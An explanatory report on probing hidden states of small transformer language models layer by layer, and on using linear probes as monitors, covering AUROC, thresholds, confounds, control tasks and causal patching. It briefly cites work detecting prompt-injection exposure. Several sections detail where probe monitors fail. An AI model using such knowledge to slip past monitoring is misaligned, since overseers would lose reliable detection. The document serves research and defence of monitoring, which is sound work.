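# Layer-wise representations in small transformer language models and their use for monitoring

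## Hidden states, probes and monitors

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the text. These vectors are the model's hidden states. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on saved hidden states to detect properties such as harmful intent or an unsupported claim. A probe that runs alongside a model and scores its hidden states is one form of monitor.

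A transformer has a hidden state at every layer, so a twelve-layer model can be probed in twelve places. The twelve probes may well agree, but how much evidence their agreement provides depends on how the transformer computes each layer's state from the previous one.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model can process a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and "Hello world" becomes two of them. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer also outputs 768 numbers per token.

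Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes how much weight to give the others, mixes vectors derived from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's own vector. In GPT-2 a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one whose state can reflect the whole text. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each token separately. Both parts add to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place:

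h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is a token's hidden state after l layers, and h(0) is its embedding. For example, if hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, a token might have the state (1, 0) before a layer. If attention then added (0.5, 1) and the MLP added (0.5, −0.5), its state after the layer would be (2, 0.5).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The state after layer 8 is the embedding plus everything that the first eight layers added. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The states after neighbouring layers therefore have most of their terms in common. The formula leaves out normalisation. Each part rescales its input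 before using it, but in GPT-2 the sum itself is not rescaled until after the last layer.

### Which models count as small

"Small" here means roughly 70 million to 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Much of the older work uses Google's BERT-base. Unlike in the other models named here, each token in BERT-base draws on the text in both directions, and the model normalises the sum after each addition. Newer work tends to use GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smaller members of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. The suite's paper, *Pythia* (2023), covers models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

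| Model | Layers | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 |

The Qwen layer counts come from the developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the widths come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). For Pythia, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the widths but lists one more layer per model than the table, apparently because it counts the embedding as a layer. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) lists six layers for the 70M model, which fits that explanation.

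Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use depth, which is a layer's position as a share of the total. Layer 12, for example, is the last layer of GPT-2 small but a third of the way through Qwen2.5 3B.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a separate linear classifier on every layer of a network while leaving the network itself unchanged. They tested these probes on image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which, like a transformer, builds each state by adding to the previous one. The error of probes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories fell almost steadily from 99% at ResNet-50's input to 31% after its final block. In language models, by contrast, the middle layers often work better than the last.

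Alain and Bengio explain the improvement as a change in the form of the information, since no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer's states lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph. A probe measures whether a property is linearly decodable, meaning that a very simple classifier can extract it. It does not measure whether the model uses the property, and a good score does not prove that training put the property there. In an untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, the early layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

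For a yes-or-no property the probe has this form:

z = w · h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and b is an offset. The sum z is the score, and p is that score converted to a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-2 small the probe has 769 trainable numbers. Training adjusts them to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer.

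If training on harmful and harmless texts produces w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the two-number state from before, (2, 0.5), scores 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. This makes p about 0.92, so the probe rates the text as probably harmful. A second text with the state (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and its p is about 0.27. Two very different states can get the same score if the difference between them is at a right angle to w. For example, (3, 2.5) also scores 2.5, because it differs from the first state by (1, 2), which is at a right angle to w.

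### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful texts score 2.5, 1 and −0.5, and three harmless ones score 0.5, −1 and −2. The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except −0.5 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

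AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks examples, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a text. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that the monitor flags. With a threshold of zero, the monitor in the example catches two of the three harmful texts and flags one of the three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, and the monitor still catches the same two harmful texts. Lowering it to −0.75 instead catches all three harmful texts but still flags the one harmless text.

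When harmful texts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 texts are harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% raises 80 correct flags and 999 false ones.

### From a text to a score

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give a complete recipe for a probe that estimates whether a response contains claims that the supplied source passages do not support. One of their four models, Qwen2.5 3B, falls within the small range. They ran each text through the frozen model once and stored the hidden states. Numerical precision had to match between training and use, since accidental mismatches during development lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

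The next step is to choose the layer and the tokens. A 20-token text in GPT-2 small yields 13 × 20 vectors, counting the embeddings, and a probe takes one vector at a time. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a single token position, just before the model starts its answer. Other researchers average the vectors of several tokens, which is called pooling. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the last eight tokens of a prompt, and Rathmayr and colleagues average all tokens of the response. In their comparison on Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the average reached 0.733 AUROC, and one on the second-to-last token of the response reached 0.632. A probe on the last token of the prompt reached 0.524, which is close to chance, as expected, because that token comes before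 the response and cannot draw on it.

Tsatsos standardises each coordinate before fitting w and b, as do Rathmayr and colleagues. They subtract the coordinate's average over the training texts and divide by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate. With thousands of coordinates, a probe can memorise its training texts. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5 14B, with all 5,120 coordinates and default settings, reached 0.9995 AUROC on its 15,090 training responses and 0.801 on new ones. Compressing each state to 512 combined coordinates raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894. The probe on the 3B model improved less, from 0.851 to 0.879. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well as compression.

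The test texts also have to differ from the training texts by more than a few words. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.244, well below chance. When both members of each pair were kept in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

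The last step is choosing the threshold. Zero is the natural default, since p is then one half, but a threshold that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the XSTest prompt collection. The threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a separate benchmark.

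### Numbering layers, and the last hidden state

Software for storing hidden states can lead to errors when choosing a layer. Hugging Face's library returns a list with the embedding first and then one entry per layer, which gives 13 entries for GPT-2 small. The documentation describes the later entries as the outputs of the layers. Tsatsos checked the library's code for the Qwen2 and Llama designs in version 5.19.0 and found that the last entry is actually the state after the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. The earlier entries are the raw residual stream.

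The difference is large enough to distort comparisons between layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yen measured an average vector length of 393 at layer 27 and 273 at layer 28, the last. After correction for the number of layers tested, Yen's main probe clearly beat random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of three ways of drawing those directions. A reader who treated the 28 layers as one continuous series would misjudge that result. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) avoids the problem by taking each state at the output of its layer, before the final normalisation.

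Numbering conventions also differ. Tsatsos counts layers from zero, so the last of 28 is layer 27. Yen counts the embedding as layer 0, so that same layer is numbered 28.

### Confounds

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the training data, so a probe can learn to detect it instead. If most harmful prompts in a collection contain the word "kill" and few harmless ones do, a probe can score well by detecting the word. It will then flag "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. XSTest includes such questions so that alarming words occur in both classes.

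Tsatsos compared the probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words or characters of the prompt but no hidden states. On XSTest, the best such classifier reached 0.728 AUROC and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, where the best classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes had learned more than vocabulary, but they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

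Features other than wording can also confound a probe. In the data that Rathmayr and colleagues used, response length alone predicts unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success. Which of the six language models wrote the response matters more. Their rates of unsupported content ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so any feature that identifies the model also helps to predict the label. The same probe averaged 0.857 when it was scored on each model's responses separately.

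### Judging a text and judging its writer

Rathmayr and colleagues use an observer model, which processes a finished response from another model and generates nothing itself. A small model can therefore monitor a large one, including a commercial model whose internal states are inaccessible. In their test, a single probe was used for all six models that wrote the responses. It reached 0.879 AUROC with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer and 0.894 with the 14B model. Prompting the 3B observer to judge whether the response was supported gave only 0.661, though the team tried just one prompt and did not tune it.

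Other monitors use the hidden states of the model that writes the text. Those states may contain information that never appears in the text, for instance that the model has stored one date and is about to write another. These monitors require access to the model's internals and a probe fitted to that model, although Tsatsos found that a probe trained on a base model kept nearly all its accuracy on versions of the model that developers had trained further.

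A probe can also fall between the two uses. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* probes a model's hidden state just before it answers, but the label is whether the text the model has just read contains instructions planted by an outsider. A high score shows that the hidden state registers the planted text. Predicting whether the model will obey those instructions requires labels based on what it does next.

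## What can be read at different depths

According to a common account, the early layers of a transformer hold information about words, the middle layers about grammar and the late layers about meaning. This account comes largely from two 2019 studies of BERT. Later work on newer models supports the claim about early layers better than the other two. It also shows that the last layer is rarely the best one to probe.

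### The BERT studies of 2019

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained classifiers for ten tasks on each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The input was the hidden state of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. Although this token comes first, its hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. Two of the tasks concern the surface of the sentence, three its syntax and five its meaning, in a broad sense that includes tense and number. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

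| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Main parts of the sentence | syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Normal or altered word order | syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
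| Number of the subject | meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | meaning | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Tense | meaning | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Normal or swapped clauses | meaning | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |
| Original or replaced noun or verb | meaning | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |

The surface tasks peak first, at layers 3 and 4. The order of the syntactic and semantic tasks is less clear. Subject number, which Jawahar and colleagues count as semantic, peaks at layer 6, while word order, which they count as syntactic, peaks at layer 9. Accuracy on many of the tasks also barely falls after the peak. For tense, it drops by half a percentage point between layers 9 and 12.

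Accuracy on sentence length, by contrast, falls by almost 27 points. Jawahar and colleagues ran the same tasks on a BERT with random weights, and at layer 12 this untrained model scored 90.9% on sentence length, far above the trained one. On word order it stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. They suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of simple properties such as length.

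They also tested whether a probe could predict from the state at a masked verb if the verb should be singular or plural. This is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "keys" is plural but "cabinet" is singular. With no intervening noun, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8, the best layer. With one intervening noun, it fell to 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8. With four, the best layer reached only 48.9%. The layer a probe needs therefore depends on the difficulty of the example as well as on the property.

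Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave each probe several layers at once. They worked mainly with BERT-large, which has 24 layers and about 340 million parameters, on eight tasks in which the probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases. In one version, the probe receives a weighted average of all layers, with the weights learned alongside the probe. Large weights on late layers indicate that the useful information is easiest to extract there.

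In the other version, Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the last layer. They recorded how much each added layer raised the score and calculated an average depth from these gains:

expected layer = Σ l · gain(l) / Σ gain(l), for l from 1 to the last layer

Suppose a probe scores 80 using only the embeddings, 88 when layer 1 is added, 92 when layer 2 is added, and still 92 with later layers. The gains are 8 and 4, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4) / 12, or about 1.3.

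Both methods placed parts of speech first, then phrases, then grammatical links between words, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and last coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). BERT-base showed the same general order at roughly the same relative depths. The two methods disagreed about the depths, however. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that solve the easy cases. For instance, the embeddings alone were enough for 89% of part-of-speech tags. They also found that grammatical information tends to concentrate in a few layers and that semantic information spreads across nearly all of them.

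Individual sentences can depart from the average order. In one test sentence, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes limited to the early layers of BERT-base labelled "toronto" as a place. With more layers, the probes first identified it as the party that was beaten and then changed the label to an organisation, the sports team.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested 25 models, including BERT-base, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 1.5B and several with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its probes predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes recovered the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers and were less accurate in deeper layers. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy for English inflection stayed at 90% to 100% in every layer.

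The result for lemmas agrees with the BERT studies. A probe can read inflection from any layer. It is less clear whether a more flexible classifier could recover lemmas from the later layers, because Li and Subramani report in one place that a small neural network beat the linear probe on lemmas, and in another that it did worse.

### Intermediate layers against the last layer

The studies so far concern grammar and single words. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how well each layer of Pythia, Meta's Llama 3, BERT and Mamba represents whole texts. The version of Llama 3 they analysed most closely has 8 billion parameters, which is above the small range. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and carries a running summary from one token to the next.

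The team used each layer's output as an embedding of the text and scored it on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten are classification tasks, such as detecting toxic conversations. Nine test how well the embeddings reflect the similarity between two sentences, and the rest involve grouping texts by topic, ranking them by relevance and recognising duplicates.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average absolute improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours the intermediate layers because it sets the best of many against a single fixed layer. Chance could therefore explain part of a 2% gain, though it is unlikely to explain much of a 16% gain.

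Skean and colleagues' explanation is that the last layer specialises in the model's training task, which for Pythia and Llama 3 is predicting the next token (autoregressive training). Image models provide some support. AIM, a transformer that predicts the next patch of an image, also performed best at its intermediate layers, while four image models with other training tasks kept improving up to the last layer. But two of these four, BEiT and MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches, much as BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and BERT's best layer was an intermediate one. The training task alone therefore does not explain all the results.

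### Matrix-based entropy and mid-depth compression

To describe what changes between layers, Skean and colleagues measure how widely the hidden states of a text spread out. They put the states into a matrix Z with one row per token and calculate K = ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of rows. The eigenvalues of K give the amount of squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p(1), p(2) and so on, which add up to 1. Matrix-based entropy is then

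S = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ p(i)^α

The parameter α determines how strongly large shares dominate the result. Skean and colleagues typically use α = 1. The formula would then divide by zero, so they take its limit, which is the ordinary Shannon entropy:

S = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

For a text of two tokens with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If the second state is (0.8, 0.6), the two states point in similar directions, with a dot product of 0.8. The eigenvalues become 1.8 and 0.2, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to about 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second.

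On Wikipedia articles, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. BERT-base's entropy stayed high throughout, with only mild changes, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper dips. The dip also deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. Within a layer, the outputs of attention and the MLP showed little compression by themselves, but the entropy dropped markedly once the model added them to the residual stream.

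Skean and colleagues think the dip occurs because a model that can draw only on earlier tokens filters out detail in its middle layers, while BERT has less need to because the whole text is available at every layer. AIM has a similar dip, which fits this view. But compression cannot be the only reason intermediate layers do well on the 32 tasks, because BERT has no comparable dip and its intermediate layers still beat its last one.

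Li and Subramani instead measured compression by counting how many principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most) are needed to account for 90% of the variance.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 small | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
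| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 1.5B show an extreme dip, and BERT-base again shows almost none. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are also autoregressive, but at this threshold neither has its lowest count in the middle. At a threshold of 50% of the variance, Gemma 2's count does fall from 216 in the first layer to 8 in the middle, then rises to 11 in the last, but Llama 3.1 8B's middle count is 240, still far above the 35 of its last layer. Autoregressive training evidently does not always lead to strong compression at mid-depth.

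Directions with low variance can also carry information. In the middle of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one direction carries at least 90% of the variance, yet linear probes still read inflection there with at least 90% accuracy. A few states with very large values are enough to make one direction dominate like this. A single number per word could hardly separate all the inflection classes, so the probes probably use directions that contribute very little variance. Keeping only the top few components before training a probe may therefore discard the signal.

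### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes need labelled examples. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead uses the model's own final step. After the last layer, a language model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores called logits, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

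p(l) = softmax(W · LN(h(l)))

W is the unembedding matrix and LN the final normalisation. Applying them directly to an intermediate state assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, as Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. In a simple example without normalisation, the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" with the row (1, 0) in W and "no" with the row (0, 1). An intermediate state of (2, 0.5) gives logits of 2 and 0.5, so "yes" gets a probability of 0.82. If the remaining layers then add (−1, 2), the final state is (1, 2.5), and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.82.

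Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens. They trained a matrix and an offset for each layer to convert the hidden state into a prediction of the model's final output. If the remaining layers add about (−1, 2) on most texts, the tuned lens can learn this shift and give "no" as the likely output, so it is better for forecasting the model's output. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state already was to an answer.

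In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences about how people in short stories were related. In a simple story, Michael has a son named John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Elizabeth is to Michael. The models ranged from 120 million to 14 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In all of them, the logit lens gave family words such as "daughter" or "uncle" a very high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. This happened latest in the Qwen2.5 models, and in Pythia the probability rose and fell between layers.

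The smaller models mostly chose the wrong relative, so for them this shows only that the right kind of word becomes readable. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to easy stories appeared several layers before correct answers to hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

### Proposed phases of processing

Curth and colleagues connect the two-thirds mark to a proposal that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark made in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). It divides the layers into four phases:

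- In detokenisation, the model turns raw tokens, many of them fragments of words, into more meaningful units.
- In feature building, it works out properties of the text.
- In prediction building, it combines these features into candidates for the next token.
- In sharpening, it suppresses irrelevant features and settles the prediction.

Curth and colleagues also cite Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2025), who divide the layers differently, into an early stage that mixes in context, a compression stage, and a late stage that builds task-specific representations. The compression stage matches the entropy dip in Pythia.

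The evidence for the phases is uneven. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's earliest layers settle soon after training begins, which they take as support for detokenisation. The family-story results fit the step from features to predictions, because the answer words appear only after about two thirds of the layers. They fit sharpening less well, because in almost all the models the probability of family words dropped again in the final layers and the prediction became more spread out. Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers may be correcting overconfidence. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hardest stories reached up to 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last. The researchers attribute part of this fall to the prompts, which did not follow the format the model was trained on.

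### Word meaning and the last layer

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied a much wider range of meaning than the BERT studies. They probed for 58 properties of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, most of them measured through people's ratings or reaction times. Five of their ten models are BERT-like, with 304 to 570 million parameters. The other five are autoregressive models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, far larger than the small models this report covers.

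Tikhomirova and Wulff found that their results depended considerably on how they obtained a word's hidden state. They compared using the word on its own, using it in a fixed question about its meaning, and averaging over 50 sentences that contain it. States from words in context gave better scores for every property. These scores also varied less across layers, staying at 80% to 90% of the peak across much of the network. Words in isolation gave later and more pronounced peaks, so a sharp peak at one layer may partly reflect the researcher's choice of input.

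The order of the properties was more stable. Frequency and similar properties of usage peaked in early layers, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning peaked in later ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by depth in each model, using the averaged sentences. The rank correlation exceeded 0.30 for every pair of models and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. This extends the general direction of the BERT findings to newer and larger models.

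The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated selectivity by taking a probe's R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it predicts on new words, and subtracting the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. The shuffled probes had R² values between −0.58 and −0.01, so they did worse than always guessing the average, and subtracting these negative values raised the score. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.50 and a shuffled value of −0.20 would score 0.70, while a layer with 0.55 and −0.05 would score 0.60, although it predicts the real ratings better.

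The choice of score matters mostly for the BERT-like models. The best layer fell in the last fifth of these models in 7% of cases when measured by selectivity and in 30% when measured by plain R². In the autoregressive models, it fell there in less than 1% of cases with either score. The average losses in these late layers were modest, about 0.03 to 0.07 depending on the type of model and the score.

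Tikhomirova and Wulff warn that when a linear probe scores lower in the last layer, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot read. Suppose that positive examples have the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative examples have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one.

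### Control tasks

A high score can mislead as well, because a probe may reach it by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they give each distinct word a random tag and keep it wherever the word occurs. Every "dog" might count as an adverb and every "the" as a verb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

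selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's control is stricter than Tikhomirova and Wulff's shuffled ratings. Words from its training set recur in its test set, so a probe can do well by memorising their labels. With shuffled ratings, nothing the probe learns in training helps it on new words.

Hewitt and Liang applied their test to ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. Instead of a transformer, ELMo uses recurrent layers, which process a text word by word. The figures below are percentages.

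| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On layer 1, the neural network probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising. This is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes. Even linear probes have more capacity than they need. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to ten dimensions, accuracy stayed at 97.0% and selectivity rose to 33.0.

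Layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1, where it helps the probe guess the part of speech. The same could happen in the early layers of a transformer, which is a reason not to rank layers by small differences in accuracy. However, when the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, the simplest probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2).

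*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its prompt-based method reached 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The hidden states may supply information that helps with the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which is higher when the probe has to memorise.

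Control probes also work for confounds other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict which hidden states from a written-out solution help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the solution help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. At the layers of the main analysis, all 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average.

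On the words Li and Subramani tested, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. The low figure for lemmas is less of a problem than it seems, because learning to map "walked" to "walk" mostly means memorising one label per word, so the real task and the control task are almost equally hard.

### Decodable information and used information

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, and the second is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. If all later layers, including the output step, use only the first coordinate, a probe on the second is always right, but removing that coordinate would not change the text the model writes. Tenney and colleagues give this caution about their own BERT results. A monitor that judges finished texts can work with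 such unused information, but a claim that a probe has found the reason for a model's behaviour needs more evidence.

That evidence has to come from an intervention, in which researchers change the hidden state, let the model continue from there, and check whether the output changes. In the example, changing the first coordinate would affect the output, but changing the second would not. A probe cannot detect this difference because it only records which states and labels occur together.

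Curth and colleagues used an intervention called causal patching on their family stories. They took a story, replaced one relation in it, such as "brother" with "father", and kept only cases in which the model's answer changed. Then they ran the altered story again and overwrote the hidden state of one token at one layer with the state from the original story. The measure is how far this brings back the original answer:

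recovery = (d(patched) − d(altered)) / (d(original) − d(altered))

The difference d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If d is 3 for the original story, −1 for the altered story and 2 after patching, recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4. Negative recovery counts as zero. Because the two stories differ in only one word, the effect must come from information about that word.

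The effect of a patch depends on the token and layer where it is applied. At the replaced word, patching the embedding always restores the original answer, but patching a later layer fails once the word's information has moved to other tokens. At the last token of the story, a patch works only after the information has arrived. A patch can therefore have no effect even when the model uses the property, since the model may already have copied it elsewhere. In the pretrained models, information generally began to move between tokens at earlier layers when the chain of relations was longer.

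Patching replaces a whole hidden state. Researchers can test the particular direction that a probe has found by adding a vector along it, which is called steering. Li and Subramani added inflection vectors to hidden states and changed their classifiers' predictions by 0.9 to 1.0 on average, close to the maximum. But they didn't measure the effect on the text the models generated, so the experiment confirms that inflection is decodable but leaves open whether the models use it.

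## How similar the layers are to one another

Linear probes can read a word's inflection from any layer of GPT-2 small or Qwen2.5 1.5B, possibly because a token's vector is nearly the same at every layer. Researchers test this by measuring the angle between a token's vectors at two layers, by comparing how two layers arrange a set of texts, and by removing a layer to see how much worse the output gets.

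### Cosine similarity and angles

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| · |y|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The angle between them is θ = arccos(cos(x, y)). In an earlier example, a layer changed a token's state from (1, 0) to (2, 0.5). The dot product is 2 and the lengths are 1 and about 2.06, so the cosine is 0.97 and the angle is 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. The state also roughly doubled in length, which the cosine does not measure.

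The states at neighbouring layers tend to be similar because each layer adds an update to the previous state instead of replacing it. For example, an update perpendicular to the state and half as long turns it by only about 27 degrees, so the old and new states have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

It is also harder for later layers to change the state's direction, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. Before training, every layer's update has about the same expected length, while the state it is added to keeps growing. Suppose the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Four vectors add up to a length of 2, and the fifth turns the sum by 27 degrees. Twenty-five add up to a length of 5, and the next turns the sum by 11 degrees. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers,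 but most developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is far above the small range, Csordás and colleagues found that updates became much smaller relative to the state around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers.

### Updates in the middle layers

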